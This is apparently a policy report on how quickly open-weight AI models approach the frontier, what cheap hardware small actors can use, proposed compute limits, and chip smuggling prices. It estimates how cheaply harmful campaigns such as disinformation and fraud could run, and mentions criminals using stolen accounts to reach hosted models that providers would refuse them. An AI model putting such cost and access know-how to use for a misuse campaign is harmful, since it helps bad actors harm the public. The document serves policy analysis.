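Epoch AI measures general capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day in the 2026 period, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date when the frontier was not significantly better. The lag is the time between those two dates, and the four-month figure is its average over the period.

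"Not significantly better" is a generous standard. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. Both scores are uncertain by several points, so they can count as equal under this method. If catching up requires an open-weight model to score strictly higher than the closed one, the average lag rises from four months to six.

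A lag in months also doesn't show how much better the frontier models are. In June 2026, yaroslavvb matched GLM-5.2's performance to that of a closed model from only 3.4 months before. But Claude Fable 5, the best closed model at the time, scored 60 on the same index, while GLM-5.2 scored 51. Just after a large jump at the frontier, open-weight models can be a few months behind and still much weaker. As with chess engines, this matters most to an actor competing with people who have the best model.

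Cybersecurity has received the closest attention. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) treats the lag between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders to use the best closed models before attackers get something similar without safeguards. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 performed about as well on 70 short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it matched a model almost seven months older, though AISI had fewer of these tests and considers them weaker evidence. The lag had been 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

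AISI cautions that these results do not show whether open-weight models will soon match the jump in ability of two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, in April 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity when it came out, but significantly behind the strongest closed US models. By October its successor, GLM-5.3, was 6 to 7 months behind the frontier, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Epoch AI also found that an open-weight model could do some advanced cyber work for roughly $1,000 a time.

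### Why private tests show a longer lag

Estimates based on public benchmarks probably make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are. A 2026 analysis of about 110 results on 17 benchmarks put the lag at 4 to 6 months on benchmarks with public questions and 8 to 10 months on those with private questions. The analysts set a series of score thresholds on each benchmark and measured the time between the first closed model crossing each threshold and the first open-weight model doing so.

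The most likely explanation is that developers of open-weight models train more heavily on public test questions or similar material. They can do this deliberately to raise their scores, or accidentally by failing to remove the questions from their training data. Neither is easy with a private test. Epoch AI cites the same pattern as one reason its four-month estimate may be too short.

Other differences between the tests could exaggerate the private lag. People who run private benchmarks often use outside companies to host Chinese open-weight models so that the developers never see the questions, and some of these companies may run the models badly. OpenAI also had access to some problems from FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks, which may have raised its models' scores. The size of the difference is therefore uncertain, but tuning for public tests is a plausible enough explanation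 that the lag of 8 to 10 months seems the safer guide to real work.

If the same correction applied to small models, the seven-month lag Epoch AI found on GPQA Diamond would become about 13 months. That is close to the 12.4 months it found on LM Arena, although the agreement could be a coincidence.

It is unclear whether the lag is growing. In the analysis of 17 benchmarks, it was shortest around January 2025, when R1 came out, and has since grown on both public and private tests. But AISI found that it had shrunk in cybersecurity. All these estimates leave out unreleased models that companies use internally, so the lag behind the best existing models is probably longer.

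### The cost of training the model

The lag is short only if someone with a large budget trains a model and releases it. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train Kimi K2.5, which would cost about $9.6 million at the March 2026 contract price for H100s. Including experiments and failed runs, the total could reach $38 million, based on Cottier and colleagues' range. An actor with $100,000 could not pay for even the final run, but could rent a server and use the model immediately because Moonshot released the parameters.

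Small models also depend on large ones. Epoch AI lists distillation as one reason for the short lag on consumer cards, along with better GPUs and the growing scale of open-weight training. In its data, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B scored 47% on GPQA Diamond in September 2024. DeepSeek then trained a Qwen model of the same size on answers from R1, and the result scored 62% in January 2025. The new version needed no more memory than the old one, so it could run on the same card.

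Better GPUs have mattered less than their place in that list might suggest. Epoch AI calculates that a model with 27 billion parameters needs 23.8 gigabytes of memory, so Qwen 3.8 27B just fits on an RTX 4090, which Nvidia launched in 2022. Someone who bought one then can now run much better models at home on the same card, because Alibaba and other developers chose to release them.

Those choices can change quickly, for reasons other than chip prices. Classmethod (2026) noted in July that Alibaba had kept its flagship Qwen3.6-Max closed and released only mid-sized models from that generation. A few weeks later, *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* ranked the next flagship second among open-weight models.

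AISI points out that a release is permanent, since people can copy the parameters and run them where nobody can monitor their use. Limits that companies or governments place on future releases would therefore leave existing models in circulation. But if releases stopped, the lag would grow by about a month every month until someone with a smaller budget could afford to train a better model.

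## Simulated workloads on old and cheap hardware

A short capability lag means that a cheap machine can soon run a model as capable as an older frontier model, but that model may not be good enough for a given purpose. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026), by a researcher at the policy institute RAND, starts with harmful campaigns that people have already carried out, estimates how much computation an AI model would need to reproduce them, and compares the results with the speed of an old accelerator, the V100. No one else has used old accelerators so directly to measure small actors' access to capable AI.

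### From past campaigns to chips

Puri first estimated how large a model an actor would need, using scores for over 5,000 open-weight models from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Each model's score was its average on six benchmarks. For each date, Puri took all the models above a given score and recorded the 25th percentile of their sizes. For a score of 35%, that size fell about tenfold in a year. In the rest of the study, Puri assumed models with fewer than 30 billion parameters.

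The campaigns covered deceptive emails, disinformation posts, fraud with cloned voices, and fake images. Their sizes were based on past cases rather than chosen arbitrarily, because the answer depends on whether a campaign has a thousand posts or a million. The disinformation campaign was based on a network of automated accounts that posted about 65,000 messages around the UK's Brexit referendum.

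Puri then broke each campaign into text, image and audio tasks, and measured how much arithmetic and memory traffic each task needed on a V100. The speed an actor needs follows from a simple division:

required speed = total work for all tasks ÷ time available

Puri did this calculation once for arithmetic, in FLOP/s, and once for memory, in gigabytes per second. Many inputs were uncertain, so Puri used a Monte Carlo simulation to repeat the calculation with random values for the number and length of messages, the time available and the model's size, and kept the middle 95% of the results. Puri then multiplied the upper end by ten to allow for work the simulation left out, such as reasoning before an answer, and divided the lower end by ten to allow for more efficient software.

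A single V100 or Apple M2 Ultra could handle much of the resulting range, and US export controls covered neither chip. Ten V100s were more than enough to meet the upper estimate for every campaign. Puri noted that ten would cost "mere thousands of dollars" on eBay.

### Checking the estimate

Hobbyists' measurements suggest that ten V100s are more than enough for text workloads. The largest text workload in Puri's ranges is 12.5 million tokens over at least 15 days. Tom's Hardware's *Homelabber's $3,500 build straps four 32GB Nvidia V100s* describes a home-built machine that runs Qwen3.8 27B at about 40 tokens a second on one card, or 285 on all four when they handle many requests at once. At those speeds, one card would produce 12.5 million tokens in under four days, and all four would produce ten times as many in about five days, not counting the time spent processing prompts.

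An actor with $1,000 could almost afford enough hardware for the same volume. Tom's Hardware's *Three 'e-waste' Nvidia V100s hit 100 tokens per second* describes a machine with three smaller V100s that cost $1,042, excluding memory, storage and a case. It ran a 27-billion-parameter model at 24 tokens a second, or 12.5 million tokens in six days.

The tenfold allowance could be far too small for other kinds of work. Some reasoning models average 20,000 tokens per answer, 200 times the length of a 100-token post. Short posts rarely need that much reasoning, but long tasks such as finding a way into a computer network do. Puri's estimate does not cover those tasks, so Epoch AI's figure of roughly $1,000 for one piece of advanced cyber work is a better guide to their cost.

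It is less certain that models under 30 billion parameters would be persuasive enough. Puri cites Hackenburg and colleagues, who found that open models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group. In other experiments, people recognised fake faces and voices about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The evidence on deceptive emails is weaker because it comes from Claude 3.5, a hosted model. Several models with under 32 billion parameters had overtaken Claude 3.5 in a chatbot ranking based on users' votes, and Puri infers from this that small models could write them as well. Those votes do not measure success at deception, and Puri accepts that the case for small models is not fully proven.

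Old chips can hold models much larger than 30 billion parameters, though, so that limit matters less than it seems. Tom's Hardware's *Lawyer's $9,450 private AI server of 12 used Nvidia V100s* reports on a law office that runs DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on its own hardware. Stored at 4 bits, most of that model's parameters take up 279 gigabytes, many times the memory a 30-billion-parameter model needs.

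Puri's study appeared in January 2026, but its leaderboard data come from sources dated May 2025 or earlier. The best average score on the leaderboard was then 52%. Small models have improved a great deal since, so the hardware estimate is probably too high. The tenfold fall in size is less reliable, because a percentile depends on which models people choose to upload. Many fine-tuned copies of one good small model would lower the percentile without any new progress.

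The study gives no price history for the V100. The price of the 32-gigabyte version has since risen, from roughly $400 to $900 by November, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lawyer builds private AI server with eight used Nvidia V100 GPUs*, so ten would now cost $9,000. "Thousands of dollars" is still accurate, but the twelve cards in the lawyer's server would now cost more than the whole machine did.

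### What the chips do not supply

Using old data-centre chips also takes skill. Hackaday's *Getting A Proprietary-Bus GPU Onto PCIe Enables Cheaper Local LLMs, For Now* (2026) reports that a 16-gigabyte V100 was available for about $100 in May. It was cheap because it did not fit an ordinary computer, and an adapter cost another $100. The builder of the four-card machine had to replace the computer's firmware, solder a connection and 3D-print cooling ducts. TechRadar's *You can grab an AI mini PC housing an Nvidia Tesla GPU* notes that Nvidia is also ending software support for the V100. Owners will therefore increasingly have to rely on old or modified software.

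A campaign also needs more than text and images. The email simulation assumes that the attacker already controls the necessary corporate accounts, and getting them may well be the hardest part. Generating as many posts as the Brexit network did would not supply the roughly 13,000 accounts it used or make anyone believe the posts. Puri says that campaign is thought to have influenced the referendum, but the number of posts is not evidence that it did.

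The simulation does show convincingly that a lack of computing power is unlikely to stop a small actor from running a campaign of this kind. In *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, Sytsma (2026) concludes from a more general model of falling costs that governments should concentrate on the other inputs needed to turn an AI capability into harm, since these may stay scarce after the models are widely available.

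### Ordinary work needs as much compute

If a regulator lowered compute thresholds enough to cover such campaigns, the thresholds would catch legitimate users first. Puri estimated the compute for five ordinary workloads and concluded that each needed more than any of the campaigns.

Puri's own inputs do not support such a strong claim. Running a language model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token. At the middle of Puri's ranges, the two campaigns that are mainly text would need about 130,000 and 180,000 trillion FLOP. The table compares these figures with Puri's estimates for ordinary work.

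| Workload | Trillion FLOP |
|---|---|
| Transcribing a day's calls at a call centre with 20 staff | 10–100 |
| Screening a day's email for 1,000 employees | 100–1,000 |
| Recognising objects during four hours of automated driving | 10,000–100,000 |
| Either text campaign | 130,000–180,000 |
| Predicting the structures of 559 proteins with AlphaFold | 100,000–1 million |
| Training a recommendation system once | 1 million–10 million |

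Only the recommendation system clearly needs more compute than the text campaigns, and the protein work needs a similar amount. Puri also miscalculates the email figure, multiplying 1,000 employees by 100 emails per employee and 100 tokens per email to get 800,000 tokens instead of 10 million. With the correct total, email screening needs about 10,000 trillion FLOP, which is still less than a typical text campaign.

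Elsewhere Puri claims only that harmful and ordinary workloads overlap heavily. The numbers support that, and the overlap is enough to make a very low threshold impractical. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, ten V100s are only about a third faster than one RTX 5090, so a limit set at the speed of ten V100s would apply to anyone with two RTX 5090s. It would also apply to many laboratories and businesses, and an inspector could not tell their computations from harmful ones by size alone.

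### Harms that grow with scale

Limits on compute could still restrain harms that grow with the amount of compute an actor uses. Puri raises this reply and accepts it for mass surveillance and swarms of automated drones, but argues that a large impact does not always require large scale. A modest number of posts might affect a close vote, and someone designing a pathogen might need very little compute to do enormous damage.

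The reply is strongest for very large operations. In 16-bit arithmetic, a V100 is about an eighth as fast as an H100, so ten V100s are equivalent to about 1.3 H100s. An operation a thousand times as large would need about 1,300 H100s. *Data Center GPU Prices* (Laurent, 2026) puts a server with eight H100s at $250,000 to $320,000, so 1,300 would cost roughly $40 million to $50 million, which is too much even for an actor with $10 million.

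However, limiting the size of each cluster would do little to prevent this, because thousands of separate machines can write messages or analyse recordings without communicating. To restrain such an operation, a government would have to limit the total number of chips an actor could use, wherever they were.

### A limit of 16 H100s

The lowest hardware limit in a detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead. Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility under international monitoring. The draft measures capacity in "H100-equivalents",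 so the limit applies to chips of every kind.

The limit is meant to support the draft's restrictions on training, which ban new runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for those above 10^22. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, using 8-bit numbers at 50% utilisation, would reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and 10^24 in two years. With 16-bit numbers at 40% utilisation, the times would be 18 days and five years. A group with an undeclared cluster could therefore train small models but would need years to train a prohibited one.

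Using more than 10^23 FLOP to modify an existing model would also be illegal. Small actors could still do plenty of fine-tuning under this limit, since fine-tuning s1-32B took only about 10^19 FLOP.

Puri's campaigns would fall well below the limit. Ten V100s have 8% of the permitted computing capacity, and about 127 would reach the limit of 16 H100-equivalents. MIRI has since added a separate limit for clusters with more than 1,280 gigabytes of the fast memory used in data-centre chips, according to *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*. Forty of the larger V100s have exactly that much. The draft lets people keep running existing models, so it is not designed to prevent the misuse that Puri studied.

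Scher and colleagues set the limit at 16 partly because very few individuals own that much hardware. Some research groups do, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares the limit to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. Under the draft, such a laboratory might have to move its chips to a monitored data centre and use them remotely. Moving the chips would be a milder burden than losing them, but it would still fall on legitimate users, as Puri's comparison suggests.

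Enforcement may be a bigger problem. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. MIRI concedes in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* that it probably isn't possible to monitor clusters of 16 H100s reliably. *Keep the Future Human* instead proposes requiring regular remote permission only for clusters capable of 10^18 FLOP/s, or about 1,000 H100s. Inspectors would have far fewer sites to find, but an unmonitored group could train a much larger model.

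### The price of a cluster at the limit

Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At Laurent's server prices for August 2026, two eight-H100 servers would cost $500,000 to $640,000. Renting 16 H100s costs about $44 an hour, or $384,000 for a year, at the October average for completed rentals, and $56 an hour at the advertised rate.

An actor with $100,000 could not buy such a cluster but could rent one for 74 days, about ten times as long as it takes to reach 10^22 FLOP. An actor with $10 million could buy at least 15 of them. But the treaty would normally require companies that rent out chips to keep them in a monitored facility, so an actor could easily avoid inspection only by buying chips.

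The cost also depends on which chips the buyer chooses. A single server with eight B200s has a capacity of about 18 H100-equivalents, so each participant in the Covenant-72B training run would have been over the limit. A buyer could instead get 127 used V100s at $900 each for $114,000, less than a quarter of the price of new H100 servers, although connecting them would take serious engineering work. The memory rule closes most of this loophole by limiting an undeclared cluster to 40 of those cards.

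### How the limit would have to move

Better chips are a reason to raise such a limit, while better algorithms are a reason to lower it. Because the H100-equivalent is a fixed unit, faster chips do not increase how much training an actor can do below the limit, but they make that training cheaper. If price-performance grows by 30% to 50% a year, the equivalent of a $500,000 cluster will cost $100,000 in four to six years. More hobbyists and small companies would then exceed the limit with ordinary equipment.

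Algorithmic progress is an argument for lowering it, because each FLOP produces a more capable model. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *g* each year, holding that capability out of reach requires:

limit after *t* years = 16 ÷ g^t

Scher and colleagues use a rate of 3-fold a year. The 16-fold and 60-fold estimates discussed earlier come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The table also includes the 1.9-fold rate for an actor whose compute stays small. The last column assumes that a consumer PC has a third of an H100's capacity, the top of the range MIRI gives.

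| Algorithmic progress per year | Limit after 1 year (H100-equivalents) | After 2 years | After 3 years | Years until the limit is one consumer PC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9-fold | 8.4 | 4.4 | 2.3 | 6.0 |
| 3-fold | 5.3 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 3.5 |
| 10-fold | 1.6 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 1.7 |
| 16-fold | 1.0 | 0.06 | 0.004 | 1.4 |
| 60-fold | 0.3 | 0.004 | 0.0001 | 0.9 |

MIRI published the draft in November 2025, so falling 3-fold a year, the equivalent limit would already be about 5 H100s, fewer than in one standard server. Scher and colleagues consider reducing the limit to 8. According to a note in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *Article II*, an online version of the same definitions, a related book describes that level as clearly safe. A limit of 8 would leave researchers just enough hardware to repeat Karpathy's nanochat runs.

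Scher and colleagues recognise that the limit cannot keep falling. They consider it wrong to monitor people's home computers, and doubt that governments could do it. They propose restricting research into better training methods, so that the limit would not have to move nearly as much. The hardware limit would then depend on a far more intrusive policy. The restriction also makes the highest rates in the table less relevant, since they include gains from imitating stronger models, which the treaty would not allow anyone to train.

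Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs of late 2025 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Sixteen H100s would take about a thousand years to do that much computation, even at MIRI's optimistic speed. If a secret project could run for at most a year, algorithms would have to become a thousand times more efficient before an undeclared cluster of that size could match those runs. That would take a little over six years if efficiency grew 3-fold a year, or about two and a half years if it grew 16-fold.

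## Surveys and records of who obtains chips and models

Few academic researchers have anything close to 16 H100s. In April 2024, Khandelwal and colleagues asked 50 academics at 35 institutions what hardware they could use for a single project. The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. Only 10% had access to H100s, then the newest data-centre chips, and 85% had no budget for renting chips in the cloud.

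Prices alone suggest that these academics had easier access to GPUs than they reported. Four A100s have about 1.3 times the peak 16-bit speed of one H100, so at the median H100 rate advertised in October 2026, $1,000 would rent equivalent computing power for nine days. But most of these academics had no money they could spend on renting GPUs. Their universities had good reason to buy instead, since a machine with eight A100s cost less than $200,000 to own and about $650,000 to reserve on Amazon's cloud for five years. Researchers had to share the machines their university bought. One reported sometimes waiting two to three days for GPUs, and another said that waits were much longer around deadlines. Forty-one percent said that their institution's cluster could not run one job across several machines, which limits the size of the models they can train.

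Khandelwal and colleagues recruited their 50 respondents by word of mouth, on Twitter and in academic Slack channels, and about 60% were PhD students. The sample is too small to compare countries, but access to hardware varied widely. Switzerland was about to give its universities 10,000 H100s, while a professor at an American liberal arts college had four gaming cards in a desktop computer.

### Hardware reported in research papers

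More recent evidence comes mostly from papers. Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, used a language model to extract the GPUs mentioned in 13,921 papers from three leading conferences on language processing. They multiplied the number of GPUs in each paper's largest setup by the chip's peak 16-bit speed. The median rose from about 91 trillion FLOP/s in 2020 to 1,248 trillion in 2025, the peak speed of four A100s.

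That is growth of about 69% a year, faster than the 30% to 50% at which new chips improved per dollar, so some research groups probably spent more or gained access to larger shared machines. Changes in reporting may also explain part of the rise, because the share of papers giving both the type and number of GPUs went from about 15% to 49%. Most of the increase came from newer chips and from setups of three to eight GPUs. A100s overtook V100s in 2023, three years after Nvidia launched them, and H100s were still a minority in 2025.

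Only 38.5% of the papers gave enough detail for the full calculation. The sample includes papers with authors from industry, who reported more hardware, so the median for universities alone is probably lower. Between 2020 and 2023, the best-equipped fifth of papers accounted for 84% to 90% of the reported computing speed.

*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 229 first authors of papers on large general-purpose models. For 140 papers, the survey had both the published GPU count and the author's own figure, and in 46% of these the author reported using more GPUs than the paper mentioned. Some authors had not counted experiments that were dropped from the final version. Published papers therefore tend to understate the hardware used to produce a result.

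The median across accepted papers was again four GPUs, but the survey only covered people who had finished a paper and put it online. A student who gave up on a project for lack of chips would not appear in it, or in the count by Chen and colleagues. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, November 2026) still used the 2024 survey for its figures on GPU access, so there may be no newer survey that asks academics directly what they can use.

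### Where cloud accelerators are

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) summarises a census of where public cloud companies offer accelerators, made in 2024 by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins. They found cloud regions (locations where a provider runs data centres for its customers) in 39 countries, and regions with GPUs in 30 of those. China and the United States together had 49 regions with GPUs, and all other countries had 52.

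The census divides the world into a "Compute North", with chips suitable for training, a "Compute South", with chips suited mainly to running models, and a "Compute Desert" with no GPUs in public clouds. It counts regions, so a region with a few hundred chips counts the same as one with tens of thousands. It also leaves out university clusters, companies' private data centres and gaming cards. Epoch AI's data on the performance of large GPU clusters, which Gomes also cites, show greater concentration, with about three-quarters of total performance in the United States and 15% in China.

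Location is a weak guide to what a small actor can use, because people can rent chips abroad. Someone in the Compute Desert with a working payment card may pay the same hourly rate as someone in California. Governments have more reason to care about location, since another state can cut off chips that are on its territory or owned by its companies. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) adds that a country can have less control over chips inside its borders than it seems to, because control also depends on who owns and supplies them.

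Gomes argues that open-weight models partly make up for missing hardware, because a country without training chips can download a trained model and run a small version on ordinary machines. This argument is strong for people who only want to use AI, since one gaming card can run a model that is months behind the frontier, wherever its owner lives.

Gomes also acknowledges that running a model cheaply does not give a country the ability to train one, and that buying access from foreign providers only changes what the country depends on. A country can still adapt a downloaded model to its own needs, as Gomes notes, and fine-tuning can be as cheap as it was for s1-32B. But the country then depends on whoever trained the base model.

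### One server at several prices

The price of a chip can depend heavily on the buyer, as it does for Nvidia's B300. The United States bans exports of the B300 to China, so Chinese buyers get it from smugglers, who buy servers legally elsewhere and divert them. The table shows how the price that traders in China quoted for a server with eight B300s changed over time. The ratios assume 6.8 yuan to the dollar and US prices of $500,000 in late 2025 and $550,000 from April 2026, as given in The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*.

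| Date | Quoted price in China | Ratio to US price |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 4 million yuan | 1.2 |
| April 2026 | 7 million yuan | 1.9 |
| June 2026 | over 8 million yuan | 2.1 |
| September 2026 | over 15 million yuan | 4.0 |
| 10 October 2026 | over 17 million yuan | 4.5 |
| Late November 2026 | 20–22 million yuan | 5.3–5.9 |

The first two prices come from The Standard's report. The June price comes from Thubron's *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million*, which cites the *Financial Times*, and the autumn prices come from *倒卖B300* in the Chinese magazine 财经杂志. For late November, The Insider's *WP* gives 20 million yuan and Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China’s Grey Market* (2026) gives 22 million.

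Black-market prices therefore more than doubled in the first half of the year and then more than doubled again. In 2024, restricted chips had been cheaper to use in China than in the United States, according to GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China*. Notebookcheck's *Billion-dollar Nvidia B200 shipments bypass US export curbs to China* reported that smugglers sold racks of B200s in 2025 at about 50% above US prices.

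Enforcement explains much of the rise. In March, US authorities prosecuted a co-founder of Supermicro, which builds servers with Nvidia's chips, and supplies from smugglers began to shrink. In November, the Commerce Department closed another route by requiring data centres abroad to get approval before giving Chinese AI companies access to large groups of advanced chips. Nvidia then asked its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's restricted AI servers advertised for $3 million in China*. Demand was also growing, because Chinese companies needed chips to serve their own customers.

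The November rule lowered prices elsewhere. Operators who had been renting to Chinese companies put their chips up for sale, and Stan (2026) reports in *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* that thousands of B300s reached the market. The hourly rent for a B300 also fell in the United States, from $7.72 in October to $7.19 in late November, but rose in China by almost 10% from mid-November, according to 方 (2026) in *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元*.

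Sources give different US prices. Thubron puts the price at around $400,000, while listings that Freedom Bunker cites run from $770,000 to $1.2 million depending on the manufacturer. The Chinese price of $3 million is 2.5 to 4 times those listings, less than the fivefold to sixfold markup that Ferreira (2026) describes in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*. Buyers in China also get less for their money, because Nvidia refuses to repair or support smuggled systems. An actor with $10 million could buy three servers at the Chinese price, compared with 18 at a US price of $550,000.

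Liu reports in *China Plans to Let Top AI Firms Buy Limited Amount of Nvidia* that Beijing planned to let some of the country's biggest AI companies legally buy a small number of H200s. A start-up would have to pay the smugglers' price for a chip that a large competitor could buy at the official price.

### The chips that small Chinese buyers want

Markups on hardware that a small actor might buy were much lower, at least until the summer. Thubron reports that the price of Nvidia's workstation card with 96 gigabytes of memory rose in China from about 50,000 yuan to as much as 130,000, or roughly $18,000, in the first half of 2026. The same card cost between $13,250 and $16,000 in the United States by August, so the Chinese premium was roughly 10% to 40%.

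Older chips became scarcer as buyers turned to them. James (2026), in *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*, found that A100 servers had tripled in price to as much as $82,000. If these servers held the usual eight GPUs, that is about $10,000 per GPU, at the bottom of the range for used A100s on the open market in March. The A100 had therefore been unusually cheap in China before the increase. An actor with $100,000 could still buy a single server.

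Renting was another way to avoid the worst markups. By April, the rent for a B300 server on a one-year contract had reached 190,000 yuan a month, or about a third of the purchase price over the full year. Chinese rents used to be lower than American ones in many cases, and Dagens PS's *Förbjudna Nvidia-chip säljs dyrt på svarta marknaden* reports that they are now often as high or higher. But they have not risen to five times the US level, so black-market purchase prices greatly overstate the cost of computation in China for anyone who can find a server to rent.

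### Quotes, seizures and approvals

Prices quoted for smuggled servers are not records of sales. 财经杂志 followed a trader who went to Shenzhen in August to buy and sell B300s and had not completed a single deal two months later. One evening he found 40 or 50 people waiting at a hotel where an owner of B300s was said to be staying, and everyone he asked was a middleman like him. Another seller would sell one server only if the buyer also ordered eight more for later delivery. One would-be customer sent him fake screenshots of large transactions. Several reporters heard similar prices from different dealers, so the rise in prices is hard to doubt, but the average price that buyers paid could be well below the quotes.

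Official records are also incomplete. The US Department of Justice broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025, according to Gomes. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, traced diverted chips through government records and trade data. It examined only six months of records and counted only chips explicitly mentioned in the documents, so it says the true number is almost certainly higher.

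Approvals, by contrast, can overstate how many chips arrive. The Insider reports that the Commerce Department approved sales of nearly 580,000 Nvidia chips to Chinese companies early in 2026, but The Standard found in April that H200s approved by both governments had yet to arrive. None of these records show how many chips reached small buyers. The Insider mentions a dealer in Shenzhen who said he had been selling Nvidia chips to Russians and Iranians for four or five years. His customers would not appear in any Chinese or American count.

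### Models that are not for sale

Most people cannot buy some of the best models at any price. On 28 October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on the Artificial Analysis index while only selected users could run it. By 18 November, two models on general sale, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, were at the top of the index. When several companies have similarly capable models, restricting one model delays access to that level of capability only until a competitor sells something as good.

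Unreleased models are harder to assess because outsiders cannot test them. *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, 2026) reports that both companies have internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If the companies did this, falling prices would become a less and less useful measure of how far a small actor is from the frontier.

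Governments can restrict models as well as chips. In October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft covers deploying restricted models abroad, but not access through websites, apps and programming interfaces. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases and would simplify licensing for open-source exports.

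Under these terms, people abroad could keep using the Chinese models they have already downloaded. Future releases are less certain because each would still need a simplified licence, which the government could refuse for a model it considered too valuable. This uncertainty matters a great deal to small actors because the short lag between frontier and open-weight models now depends largely on Chinese companies.

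### Skills, data and time

An actor with enough chips may still lack people who know how to use them. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) surveyed more than 400 AI researchers about what held their work back. More of them named talent than compute as important to a project's success and as a limit on which projects they took on. They also rejected projects for lack of data more often than for lack of compute. Academics and industry researchers gave similar answers, but people who already used a lot of compute wanted more of it.

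This survey is several years old, and AI research has since come to depend much more on large models. The researchers told AIhub that they found part of their sample by searching for people with AI job titles in the United States. These people already had some skills and probably some chips, so the survey provides little evidence about hobbyists or criminal gangs.

The papers that Chen and colleagues studied also suggest that extra hardware achieves little by itself. Papers reporting ten times the computing speed ranked only 3.5 percentage points higher in citations among papers on the same topic from the same year. The best-equipped fifth of papers had over 80% of the hardware but received 27% to 32% of the citations. However, citations measure influence on other researchers, and a paper can be influential without producing a capable model. The comparison also leaves out projects that nobody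 attempted because they needed too many chips.

Labour can cost more than hardware. In the survey by Hao and colleagues, the median project had four contributors and lasted 123 days. Renting four A100s continuously for that long would cost about $11,000 at Shanghai prices in September 2026. Employing four people full-time for the same period would cost far more in most rich countries, although many contributors were probably working on other projects too.

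AI agents now supply some of this expertise. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a proposed standard for digital signatures that had survived two years of expert review. One researcher working with the model Claude Mythos Preview found the attack in 60 hours, for about $100,000 in usage costs. Epoch AI found that an open-weight model can do some advanced cyber work for roughly $1,000, which suggests that money can now replace part of a specialist's time.

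These cases do not show that a novice could do the same, because a researcher took part in the HAWK work and Anthropic had its own model to use. An agent also cannot provide everything a project needs. Biological work, for example, still needs a laboratory and someone able to handle the materials.

### Access without payment

Some small actors pay much less than the market price, or nothing. In the United States, the ACCESS programme gives researchers time on national computing systems and has served more than 2,000 institutions. The newer National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource pilot supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. But Allen and Taufer point out that large research universities, which have the most resources of their own, accounted for about 71% of users and three-quarters of computing time on the national systems between 2014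 and 2023.

Applying for such help takes time, because grant applications require budgets, computing plans and administrative staff. Allen and Taufer cite a $293 million programme for AI in science whose first deadline came about six weeks after it opened. A small college with no grants office may find it easier to pay for a few GPU-hours than to apply for thousands of free ones.

The United Kingdom and India have similar schemes. The United Kingdom spent £250 million on the first stage of its AI Research Resource, which includes supercomputers in Cambridge and Bristol, and has promised to make the programme 20 times as large by 2030 (Salmon, 2026, *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs*). India offers subsidised GPUs to researchers and start-ups, but a vice-chancellor told Mint that universities had received only a very small share (*India's universities face GPU crunch as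 AI research drives demand*). Demand is growing quickly, and *Access to supercomputers under more pressure as AI boosts demand* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that academics are turning to the private sector.

Companies also give access away, as Lambda did for Karpathy, and some Indian universities get free or discounted use of commercial models. Anyone can use the free versions of popular chatbots within request limits, so the price of a chip barely affects access for a person who asks a few questions a day.

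Criminals can also use stolen account credentials, so that the victim pays for the computation. This may give them access to a hosted model that the provider would have refused them, until the account's owner notices the bill or the provider blocks the account. Surveys of researchers and censuses of data centres do not count these users, and the provider's records list them under someone else's name.
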